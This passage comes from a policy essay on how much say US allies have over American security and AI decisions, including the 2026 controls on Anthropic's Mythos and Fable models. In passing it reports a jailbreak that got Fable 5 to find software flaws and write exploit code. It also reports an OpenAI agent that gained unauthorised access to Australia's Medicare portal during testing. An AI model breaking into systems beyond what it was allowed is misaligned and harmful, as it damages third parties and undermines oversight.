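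NATO works by consensus, so German ministers accepted both texts. Voters could read the texts but couldn't learn how hard their government had argued before it gave way. An American embassy cable from November 2009, which WikiLeaks later published, gave them some reason to wonder. In it, a diplomat reported that Merkel's foreign policy adviser had distanced the chancellery from the idea of withdrawal, which he said Westerwelle had forced on it. If the Americans believed the adviser, they had little reason to treat the Bundestag's vote as a limit on what Merkel could accept.

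Germany could have gone beyond argument by ending its own pilots' nuclear role or setting a date for the bombs to leave, but the motion demanded neither. The main difference from Turkey is that the Americans could not lawfully bring their troops into Turkey until its parliament agreed, while the bombs in Germany would stay unless somebody acted. Germany's parliament only expressed a wish, which left the next step to the cabinet.

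The next election, in 2013, did little to help voters who mainly wanted the bombs removed. Westerwelle's Free Democrats, the party that had pushed hardest for removal, lost all their seats in parliament, mostly for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, while Merkel's party gained.

### CIA prisons in Poland, Romania and Lithuania

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and tortured some of them. Between 2002 and 2006 three of the prisons were in Poland, Romania and Lithuania, and no parliament voted on them. Poland's former president, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, admitted in 2014 that he had let the CIA use a site but said he hadn't known about the torture. Romania's former president, Ion Iliescu, made a similar admission in 2015. In Lithuania, a parliamentary committee concluded in 2009 that the security service had helped the CIA equip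 two sites without telling the country's leaders what they were for. If the committee was right, even Lithuania's elected government may not have given informed consent.

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states, ruled against Poland in 2014, Romania in 2018, and Lithuania in 2018 and 2024. Its factsheet *Secret detention sites* (2024) summarises the judgments. The court found that Poland had helped to prepare and carry out the CIA's operations and should have known that the prisoners risked serious ill-treatment. It also found that the Romanian and Lithuanian authorities had known that the CIA would subject the men to treatment that violated their rights.

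The latest judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Al Nashiri v. Lithuania* (2026), came on 7 July, more than twenty years after the CIA brought the prisoner to Lithuania. The judges declined to examine his complaints of torture and unlawful detention because a UN working group had already considered substantially the same ones. But they found that Lithuania had let the Americans transfer him out of the country despite the risk of a grossly unfair trial and a death sentence. Lithuania could have refused to host the prison in 2005, but now it can only ask the United States for assurances that it will not execute him, as the judgment requires.

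These rulings establish that an ally can't escape responsibility by leaving the Americans to run the prison. But they bind states, not the officials who agreed to the prison. When the court ordered Poland to pay two prisoners 100,000 euros each, the money came from Polish taxpayers, who hadn't known about the prison while it was open. REDRESS, a human rights organisation whose lawyers represented one of the prisoners, says that national investigations have largely failed to hold individuals or senior politicians to account.

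Much of what the judges knew came from the United States. In the Romanian and Lithuanian cases, a key source was a 2014 US Senate committee report on CIA torture. Poland failed in its duty to give the court the evidence it needed. Polish voters who wanted to know what their government had agreed to therefore learned more from US senators, whom they could not elect, than from their own ministers.

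### What an oversight committee may see

Most allied parliaments have a committee that examines the intelligence services in secret, which should help in cases like these. But originator control can limit this oversight, because governments sometimes treat their own parliament's committee as an outsider that needs the supplier's permission to see shared intelligence.

In one well-documented case, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched intercepted communications for the NSA at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, using phone numbers, email addresses and other search terms that the Americans supplied. In 2015 it emerged that some of these terms were aimed at European governments and companies, and that the BND had rejected tens of thousands of them. A Bundestag committee already investigating the NSA's activities in Germany asked for the list of rejected terms. The German government asked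 the United States for permission to share the list, did not get it, and refused to hand it over. It instead appointed a retired judge, Kurt Graulich, to read the list and report to the committee.

Opposition parties and members sued, and in October 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court sided with the government. The judges accepted that the committee had a right to evidence, but reasoned that the list was not Germany's alone to release and that releasing it without American consent could damage cooperation between the services. Graulich, whom the government had chosen, concluded that the NSA had broken its agreement with Germany, but the committee's members still had to rely on his account of what Germany had helped the Americans search for.

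The supplier has a fair argument for such a rule, because a committee includes opposition politicians, some of whom may want to end the cooperation, and every additional reader can leak. But the rule lets an American agency decide what German members of parliament learn about a German agency's conduct. It could also keep a Dutch committee from seeing how an American AI system used Dutch intelligence, even if the Dutch service had received a full explanation.

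### The case for leaving it to ministers

DCAF, a Geneva centre, notes that many countries treat military security as an "executive prerogative". John Locke argued for this in 1689 on the grounds that laws made in advance can't direct a country's dealings with foreigners, because so much depends on what the foreigners do, so those in charge must use their own judgement. Modern defenders of this view add that parliaments are slow and leak secrets, that voters can punish ministers afterwards, and that many people would rather not decide such things.

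The need for speed sometimes justifies acting without parliament's approval, but it didn't in any of these cases. The Turkish and American governments negotiated for weeks, and parliament needed one day. The CIA ran its Lithuanian prison for more than a year. When there is no time for a vote, a parliament can approve the rules beforehand or the action afterwards. Under a 2005 German law, the government can send troops immediately in an emergency but must then seek approval from the Bundestag, which can recall them.

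The argument for secrecy is harder to answer. Al-Qaeda might have attacked a prison whose address it knew, and a public debate about the Amsterdam servers would warn the gang. These risks justify hiding the address, the date and perhaps the target, but not hiding from a whole parliament that the country lets an ally hold prisoners or route attacks through its territory. The secrecy around the CIA prisons also protected officials from their own voters, and outsiders couldn't tell which purpose mattered more to those officials.

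Polish voters could do little about the CIA prisons through elections, because voters can't punish a decision they don't know about, and Kwaśniewski had been out of office for nine years when he admitted his part. Even a well-known decision competes with issues like taxes and housing, as it did in the German election of 2013. Elections work better when voters learn of a decision early and the party they want to punish still has something to lose.

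The claim that people prefer not to decide is partly true. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse found that many Americans want little part in everyday politics, provided they can trust those who run it. But people can choose to leave a matter to ministers only if they know about it. Turks knew about the troops and held strong views. Because the prisons in Poland were secret, Poles could not choose whether to leave them to Kwaśniewski.

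Defenders of discretion can reasonably reply that parliamentary consent can work badly, as it did in Turkey, where a few abstentions and a quarrel inside one party cost the country billions and damaged an alliance. But the members responsible acted openly and had to face the voters again, so their mistake is much easier to correct than a secret prison.

### AI agreements without a vote

Most agreements between governments about AI have so far been declarations or memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. Examples include the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI and the 2024 memorandum in which Britain and the United States agreed to test models together. Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, is also based on a declaration.

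Parliaments usually have a right to approve treaties, but these agreements are memoranda. The Dutch constitution requires parliament to approve most treaties, explicitly or tacitly, before they bind the country, and a British law of 2010 gives Parliament 21 sitting days to object before the government ratifies one. Neither rule applies to a memorandum. Ministers can sign it and tell parliament the next day, which counts as notification in the terms used for allies.

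Governments have good reasons to use memoranda instead of treaties. A treaty can take years to ratify, and by then the models it covers will be obsolete. Officials can revise a memorandum in weeks, and either side can easily withdraw. In December 2025, trade disputes led the United States to suspend an unrelated technology agreement it had signed with Britain three months earlier. Because such agreements aren't binding, it may hardly seem worth putting them to a vote.

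But a memorandum can have lasting effects without being binding. If a Dutch minister promises land and electricity for an American company's data centre, the building will still be there after the next election. If he promises to let American agencies use Dutch servers in an emergency, he has given the consent that would matter most to the voter in Amsterdam. He has also given up the advantage Putnam describes, because the Americans know he can sign without asking anybody, so he can't tell them that parliament would never accept their terms.

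A parliament that knows about a memorandum can demand a debate on it, and a cabinet that depends on the parliament's support will usually agree. Since 2023, US law has required the State Department to publish important non-binding agreements with other countries and send Congress the text. A senator may therefore receive an AI memorandum with the Netherlands automatically, while a Dutch member of parliament has to ask for it. But the law exempts agreements made under the authority of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, so it would not require anyone to send Congress a memorandum about the Amsterdam servers.

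## Access to American frontier AI in 2026, and a say in its use

In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold their newest models from Britain's testing institute until American agencies had examined them, despite a 2024 memorandum between the two countries on testing AI models together. This was one of several disputes that year over access to American models. Anthropic made the earliest of the disputed decisions, and Washington made most of the later ones.

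| 2026 | Decision | Who made it | What allies got |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Release Mythos to a small group only | Anthropic | Britain can test it, the EU can't |
| 2 June | Widen the group to more than 15 countries | Anthropic | A promise of access, including for the EU |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 on early government access | President Trump | No role |
| 12 June | Bar foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Apparently no warning |
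| 26 June | Restore Mythos 5 to listed organisations | Commerce Department | Nothing, since all were American |
| 30 June | Lift the controls | Commerce Department | Fable 5, with Mythos 5 still under discussion |
| August | Finish the framework for releasing models | White House | No published text |
| September | Ask companies to keep new models from Britain until American review | White House | Later access for Britain |
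| October | Drop that request, reportedly | Trump administration | Early access for Britain again |

### Mythos and the European Union

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave a preview to a small group instead of releasing the model to the public. This let the group's members repair their systems first. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the group consisted mainly of American companies, such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, along with government agencies. European banks worried that their old software was full of similar flaws, but they could not use Mythos to find them.

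The European Commission tried for weeks to get access to the model, and by 11 May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without success. The Commission was asking to use the model, and nobody was consulting it on what Anthropic or the American government should do with it.

It is hard to tell how much of the EU's exclusion was Anthropic's choice. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer quotes, thought the company might want only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a record of such work, while the EU's AI Office did not. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that AI companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it also regulates them. But the White House also opposed wider access, on security grounds, so the EU might have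 been kept out even if Anthropic had wanted to let it in. American companies still had some freedom, since in the same weeks OpenAI was offering its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the Commission and to European governments and businesses.

In early June Anthropic agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic also announced that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the programme. The EU had negotiated for access and seems to have got it from the company, though Washington must at least have tolerated the plan for now.

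### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced the wider programme, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told American agencies to design a voluntary system within 60 days. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the American government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

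The order doesn't mention allies. A foreign agency or company could presumably be a trusted partner, since the order doesn't reserve the term for Americans. But the partners are supposed to help protect critical infrastructure, and the order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order also describes the effort as "America First" cybersecurity.

Lobbyists are the only people known to have changed the order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that lobbying cut the government's exclusive period from a planned 90 days to 30. A shorter wait suits allies as well as companies, but that does not mean allies asked for it or anyone had them in mind.

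There is a good case for giving the American government a head start. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software endangers the bank until the flaw is repaired, and each additional person with early access might leak or misuse the model. Allies benefit indirectly when an American agency finds a flaw in software they also use, because the software's maker can then repair every copy. The order provides for an office to coordinate such repairs, but it does nothing for software that only a foreign government uses, such as a tax system commissioned by Dutch officials.

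### Twelve June

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners, had fewer. Three days later, the company received an order from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

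The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to the administration, Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials also feared Chinese or Russian military or intelligence agencies would misuse such models, and that the CIA director compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons.

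Anthropic disputed the evidence. It later tested the technique on other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave hackers nothing they could not already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though it says that researchers at the Commerce Department also judged its safeguards extremely strong. A temporary halt was still a defensible precaution. The order covered everything the two models could do, and by Anthropic's own account Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, and officials could not yet know whether a small hole in its safeguards would lead to a larger one.

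The reasons for a halt do not explain why the order covered a British hospital as well as a Russian intelligence service. A ban on all foreigners may have been the quickest to write. The legal basis may also have mattered, because American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export, even if that person is in California. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, this is a strained fit for a model that people only use over the internet. An export category covering the model's own files would have been more natural, but in May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the rule that would have created it.

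Allied governments seem to have been neither notified nor consulted before the order took effect. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) describes the order as "blindsiding allies". AISI had tested Fable's safeguards at Anthropic's invitation in the preceding weeks, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. The EU had been promised access to Mythos only a few days earlier.

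European politicians reacted mostly by calling for models of their own. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Others spoke of an American "kill switch". Fewer people asked for a part in deciding when Washington should use it. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner but not a democracy, asked for at least consultation. He told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" of controlling the technology, so that they would apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*).

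### How the controls came off

Officials and Anthropic talked every day for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to what he called "certain trusted partners", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex to his letter named the partners, all of them American. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model again. A Dutch employee of a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5 while the Dutch government still had no prospect of access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

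Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. Sobhan lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter, which Anthropic had promised to meet: the company would look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the American government on rules for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Lutnick could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote publicly that the two weeks had been spent ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

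Allies complained in those weeks, and more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the restrictions. This pressure may have had some effect. But the shutdown also deprived Anthropic's American customers of the models, which gave Washington strong domestic reasons to end it. The order in which access returned suggests that the domestic reasons mattered more. American organisations regained access first, then the paying public, and Anthropic was still discussing its foreign Glasswing partners with the government when the controls ended. On 1 July the Commission's spokesman said he looked forward to "intensifying" talks about Mythos, much as he had in May.

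Anthropic also promised to give American agencies earlier access to important new models, lend them staff and computing power, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and show them its reports on hackers before publication. It has worked with AISI too, but it made no such promises to Britain or any other ally in that announcement. American officials will often know about a dangerous flaw in a model when the allied governments whose citizens use it do not, unless Anthropic or Washington chooses to tell them.

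OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without an order. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after Anthropic's experience such requests were voluntary in name only. The think tank consistently criticises Trump, but the point doesn't depend on its politics, since OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its newest product overnight.

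### The G7 and Ankara

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France during the shutdown and had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This was about as good a chance for consultation as allies could hope for, because the order was only days old, Washington might still change it, and everyone concerned was present. But according to RUSI, the meeting did not cover the order and produced nothing conclusive. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security.

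There was also talk of a scheme to give "trusted partners" the most advanced models. Chatham House describes this as an attempt to renegotiate access, and warns that it would widen the gap between countries inside the scheme and those outside. Such a scheme could spare Japan or Germany another sudden cut-off if the United States bound itself to give notice. It would give them more say only if they could help write the conditions or choose the members. The company heads went further and called for a coalition led by the United States to set binding rules for frontier AI. Their proposal resembles the one Amodei had made that month.

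NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. NATO has a council where members regularly consult each other, so a member could have asked there for advance warning of the next export order. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, written shortly before the meeting, cites Politico's report that the closing statement would mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's work on cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus, and she expected informal conversations at the summit. The US State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, planned to go partly to reassure allies that the United States would not alienate them over access.

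Informal consultation can still work, as Macmillan's telephone calls with Kennedy did, but a small ally is less likely to get it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain had better access than any other ally. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has voluntary agreements with the companies to test models before release. The European complaint in May was partly that Britain could examine Mythos and Brussels couldn't.

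In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted by Mint.

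That last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's experience. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to some American organisations. American agencies may have finished testing Astra before AISI began, in which case the policy would set the order of testing and delay Britain's access rather than deny it. The executive order is consistent with this, since it gives the American government access up to 30 days before other partners. Even so, a delay can defeat the purpose of testing before release. If the American review takes 30 days and the company releases the model on the 31st, British testers will have no time to find its faults before the public can use it.

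The request went to the companies, so Britain was not formally a party to it. No official account mentions anyone asking for British views beforehand. In public, British officials played the matter down and said AISI continued to work closely with the Americans.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed itself and that companies could again give AISI early access. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment. This is the year's best candidate for a case of allied influence, because Washington's position, Britain's wish and the later change are all fairly clear, but the cause of the change is not. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met Trump in New York on 22 September and was promoting AISI as a centre for global AI safety, so he had an opportunity to object. But Trump was also becoming more worried about AI after a series of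 incidents in which AI systems had broken into other people's computers, and he might have wanted more testers for that reason. OpenAI and Anthropic may have argued for AISI too, since its tests help them find faults. British pressure probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

### The framework nobody can read

The framework that Trump ordered in June was ready by early August. On 4 August officials described it to a few technology companies and told them that the government would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News confirmed the meeting but got no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework had still not been made public on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or on 13 October. One unanswered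 question listed in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) is whether the framework forbids sharing models with foreign governments.

An ally that doesn't know the answer can't plan its own testing, tell whether a refusal comes from Washington or from the company, or hold the United States to the rules. In this respect the framework is worse for allies than the secret understandings about American bases, which the host governments had at least agreed to and had copies of. The White House may have briefed the British or others privately. If it did, they know more than American senators, several of whom had to write to the administration for basic information.

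Keeping some of the contents secret makes sense. Publishing the exact test for dangerous hacking ability might help a company train a model to narrowly pass it, or reveal to a rival state what American agencies can measure. Neither concern applies to publishing whether and when Britain may see a model.

### What access leaves out

RUSI distinguishes access for governments, for independent testers and for people defending their own networks. An ally could have all three and still have no say in how the United States uses its models. If every request allies made in 2026 had succeeded, ENISA would have Mythos, AISI would test each new model before release and Dutch companies could build on Fable without fear of suddenly losing access. The NSA could still use Mythos against any target the president allowed. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations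 against adversaries.

Access does make an ally's advice better informed, and testers can also change the product. When AISI attacked Fable's safeguards before the launch, Anthropic could fix any weaknesses AISI found, which would affect everyone who used Fable. But such safeguards restrain customers and do little to restrain American agencies that use Mythos, which has fewer of them.

### The Medicare portal

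In late September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. The site was the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Business Standard calls it one of the first known cases of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) going rogue and hacking a public agency. According to Mint, the agent reportedly targeted the site during testing.

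No American official seems to have ordered this intrusion, and OpenAI does not seem to have intended it, so nobody could have asked for Australia's consent or warned Canberra beforehand. But OpenAI did decide to run a capable agent in a setting where the agent could reach other people's computers. Australia had no say in that kind of decision, though it could have had one, for example through rules on which tests must be run on machines with no internet connection. Unlike the Americans at Pine Gap, OpenAI could reach an Australian government computer without having anything in Australia that needed approval.

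Access would not have helped much either. An Australian agency with a copy of the model might have found the weakness in the portal first, but it could not have told OpenAI how to run its tests.

After an accident like this, an ally can at best be notified, and the notice becomes less useful with every day of delay. If the company reports the break-in within hours, officials can fix the vulnerability, find out which files the agent opened and warn the people affected. After several weeks, the logs may be gone. In October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This rule would help Canberra only if Washington passed the reports on, or if companies also had to tell the victim.

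### "Domestic" surveillance

The year's most public argument about the use of American AI was between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic kept refusing, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which Chatham House notes had never happened to an American company, and Anthropic sued. Then, on 5 June, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products.

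While Anthropic's position lasted, the company had a veto over certain American uses of its models, which no ally had. The veto was about as strong as Spain's veto over the use of its runways, because the US government could buy from another company. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic's talks collapsed.

Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance protected people in the United States. It did not protect people in allied countries. American surveillance of the Netherlands, for example, is foreign intelligence, and Anthropic had said that it supported lawful foreign intelligence work. A Dutch student in Chicago may have been covered, depending on whether "domestic" referred to location or citizenship. The company had reasons to limit domestic surveillance in particular. The American government has more power over Americans than over anyone else, and a democracy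 that spies on its voters can corrupt its own elections.

The limit on autonomous weapons was broader because it did not depend on the nationality of the person in danger. It would have protected a Dutch lorry driver near the target of an American strike as much as an American driver. But Anthropic defended it largely on the grounds that current models were too unreliable for this use. A company that came to think its models were reliable enough could drop the limit without Dutch consent.

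Kerry, who was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, recalls an earlier case of the same distinction. After Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a programme that collected foreigners' communications from American internet companies, President Obama reassured the public that it did not apply to American citizens. Kerry writes that this reassurance alarmed everyone else and sent foreign customers looking for alternatives. He pressed the White House to consider the damage to American business, and in 2014 it adopted some safeguards for foreigners too. Foreign customers may have influenced that decision more through their business than they could have through their votes, though allied governments were also protesting. Nothing comparable seems to have happened in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which allied governments had no part.

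### Trump and Xi

In November 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached an understanding on human control of military AI. It concerned how the two countries would use the technology, an issue that none of the year's disputes over access had involved. American allies were not parties to the understanding and their consent was not needed, though Washington may have told or consulted some of them beforehand, as it often does before a summit.

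Allies had a partial precedent for a say in how the United States uses AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France, the two allies with nuclear weapons, had helped state this principle in 2022, when they made a similar commitment with the United States. Allies also had a part in the American declaration on responsible military use of AI, which isn't legally binding. The United States published a first version in February 2023 and revised it in discussions with other governments, and dozens of countries had endorsed it by that November.

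Most allied governments probably welcomed Trump's understanding with Xi, since they had been asking for human control of weapons for years, but that is weak evidence that they influenced it. The understanding may also affect their soldiers. If Dutch and American forces fight side by side, the Dutch must plan around any promise about when an American AI system needs a human decision, and around any later change to that promise. Allies in 2026 at least knew that Trump and Xi were talking, whereas in 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over missiles in Turkey without telling the Turkish government.

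## What allies can withhold

China, which is not an ally, provides the clearest recent case of a country changing an American decision on technology by withholding something. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, and in May Ford had to stop a factory in Chicago for a week because it had no magnets. Also in May, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, after China agreed to allow exports of the metals again.

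A country has leverage over the United States when it can withhold something the United States needs and can't soon replace, and can withstand the consequences of doing so. China had this leverage because American factories needed its magnets, new mines and refineries take years to build, and China could afford to lose the sales. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe would risk much more than lost sales because, unlike China, they rely on American forces to defend them.

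| What an ally or partner could withhold | Does the United States need it? | Could it soon find a replacement? | Could the ally or partner bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Yes, for the most advanced chips | No | Doubtful |
| Japanese materials | Yes | Some of them | Doubtful |
| Korean memory | Yes | Only in part | Probably not |
| Taiwanese chips | Yes, more than anything else here | Only slowly | No |
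| Sites and power for data centres | Somewhat | Usually | Often |
| The European market | Its companies do, its army hardly | No other rich market is as large | In part |
| Testing expertise | It is useful | Largely | Not easily, since testers would lose access |
| Home-grown models | No | – | They make it cheaper to withhold other things |

Taiwan is a partner but not a treaty ally, because the United States ended their defence treaty in 1980. American law provides for selling Taiwan arms but does not commit the United States to defend it. Taiwan could do more damage to American AI than any ally could, but doing so would risk its main protection against China.

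### The chip supply chain

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, but TSMC in Taiwan makes them with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. South Korean companies supply most of the memory that goes beside the chips.

Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells machines using it. The Dutch government could ban exports of these machines to win a say over American AI. At first, the ban would mainly slow the building of new factories, because existing factories could keep using their machines until they needed spare parts or ASML's engineers. To hurt American AI companies badly, the Dutch would also have to cut off Taiwan, where most of those companies' chips come from. A long ban would ruin ASML, which earns only 1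 per cent of its revenue in Europe, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Washington could also retaliate directly by withholding the machines' light sources, which come from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego.

Japanese companies make around nine-tenths of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to pattern chips, and about half of the silicon discs that chips are built on. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, but the Korean factories kept running. Samsung obtained photoresist from a Japanese joint venture in Belgium, Korean firms increased their own production of another of the chemicals, and some Japanese suppliers permanently lost business. The United States would probably find it harder to replace everything Japan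 makes, but the Korean case suggests that threatened customers find substitutes faster than their suppliers expect.

South Korea ranks third on the second test, behind the Netherlands and Taiwan. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to keep them from sitting idle. By industry estimates, SK Hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of it in 2025, and the American company Micron made most of the rest. Micron couldn't quickly replace the Korean supply. But chips are South Korea's largest export, and the country hosts about 28,500 American troops whom its government very much wants to keep. It is hard to imagine a South Korean president risking those exports and the troops over how the NSA uses an AI model.

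Even an ally that could withstand the consequences of withholding such supplies would struggle to use them as leverage in a small dispute. Washington would not believe a Dutch threat to stop the world's chip industry over one American cyber attack routed through Amsterdam. The threat would be more believable in a negotiation over a standing rule, such as a right to advance notice of every American operation on Dutch servers, but the Dutch would still need to convince Washington that the rule mattered enough to them to carry it out.

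### Being a chokepoint and controlling one

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, which a state can use to watch what passes through them or to cut others off. To do this, the state needs legal authority over a hub and institutions able to exercise it, so an important position in a network may not give a country power.

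An ally can host a chokepoint and still have less control over its use than the United States does. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, is a Belgian company subject to European law. When President Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, European governments wanted Iranian banks to stay connected. SWIFT disconnected several of them anyway that November, most likely because it feared American sanctions on itself and on the banks represented on its board.

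American export law works similarly for chips. Under its foreign direct product rules, the Commerce Department can control goods that foreign companies make abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that these rules already reach some chipmaking machines. In December 2024 Washington used such a rule to restrict Korean companies' sales of advanced memory to China. It exempted Dutch and Japanese companies from a related rule on machines, largely because their governments had adopted similar controls after American pressure.

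The Netherlands is now contesting a further American restriction on the Dutch company ASML. The MATCH Act, one of the bills Amodei praised in June, would limit ASML's sales and servicing of an older type of machine in China. IO+ reported in early December that Congress was adding the act to the annual defence bill despite strong opposition from the Dutch and French governments. There is no public sign that the Dutch threatened to withhold anything in return.

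American law can forbid ASML to sell a machine to a Chinese factory, but it can't compel the Dutch government to license the export of one to a factory in Arizona. The Dutch can therefore refuse, but not without risking that Washington will cut off ASML's American parts.

### Sites, the European market and testers

Data centre sites do well on the third test, since a government that refused one might win votes. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes tens of thousands of people protesting in the Philippines against a proposed American-led technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. But sites do badly on the second test. Unless electricity were scarce almost everywhere, the companies could look for land in another country, much as American bombers found another runway when Spain refused.

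Access to the European market is harder to replace. American companies have changed their products before to keep selling in Europe, and the European Union gained a new way to press them on 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, have the model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Most allied countries place no comparable duty on developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found that none of the nineteen legally requires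 developers to evaluate their models.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So although the Commission could make Anthropic stop selling Fable to Dutch offices, it couldn't stop the NSA using Mythos against a Dutch network.

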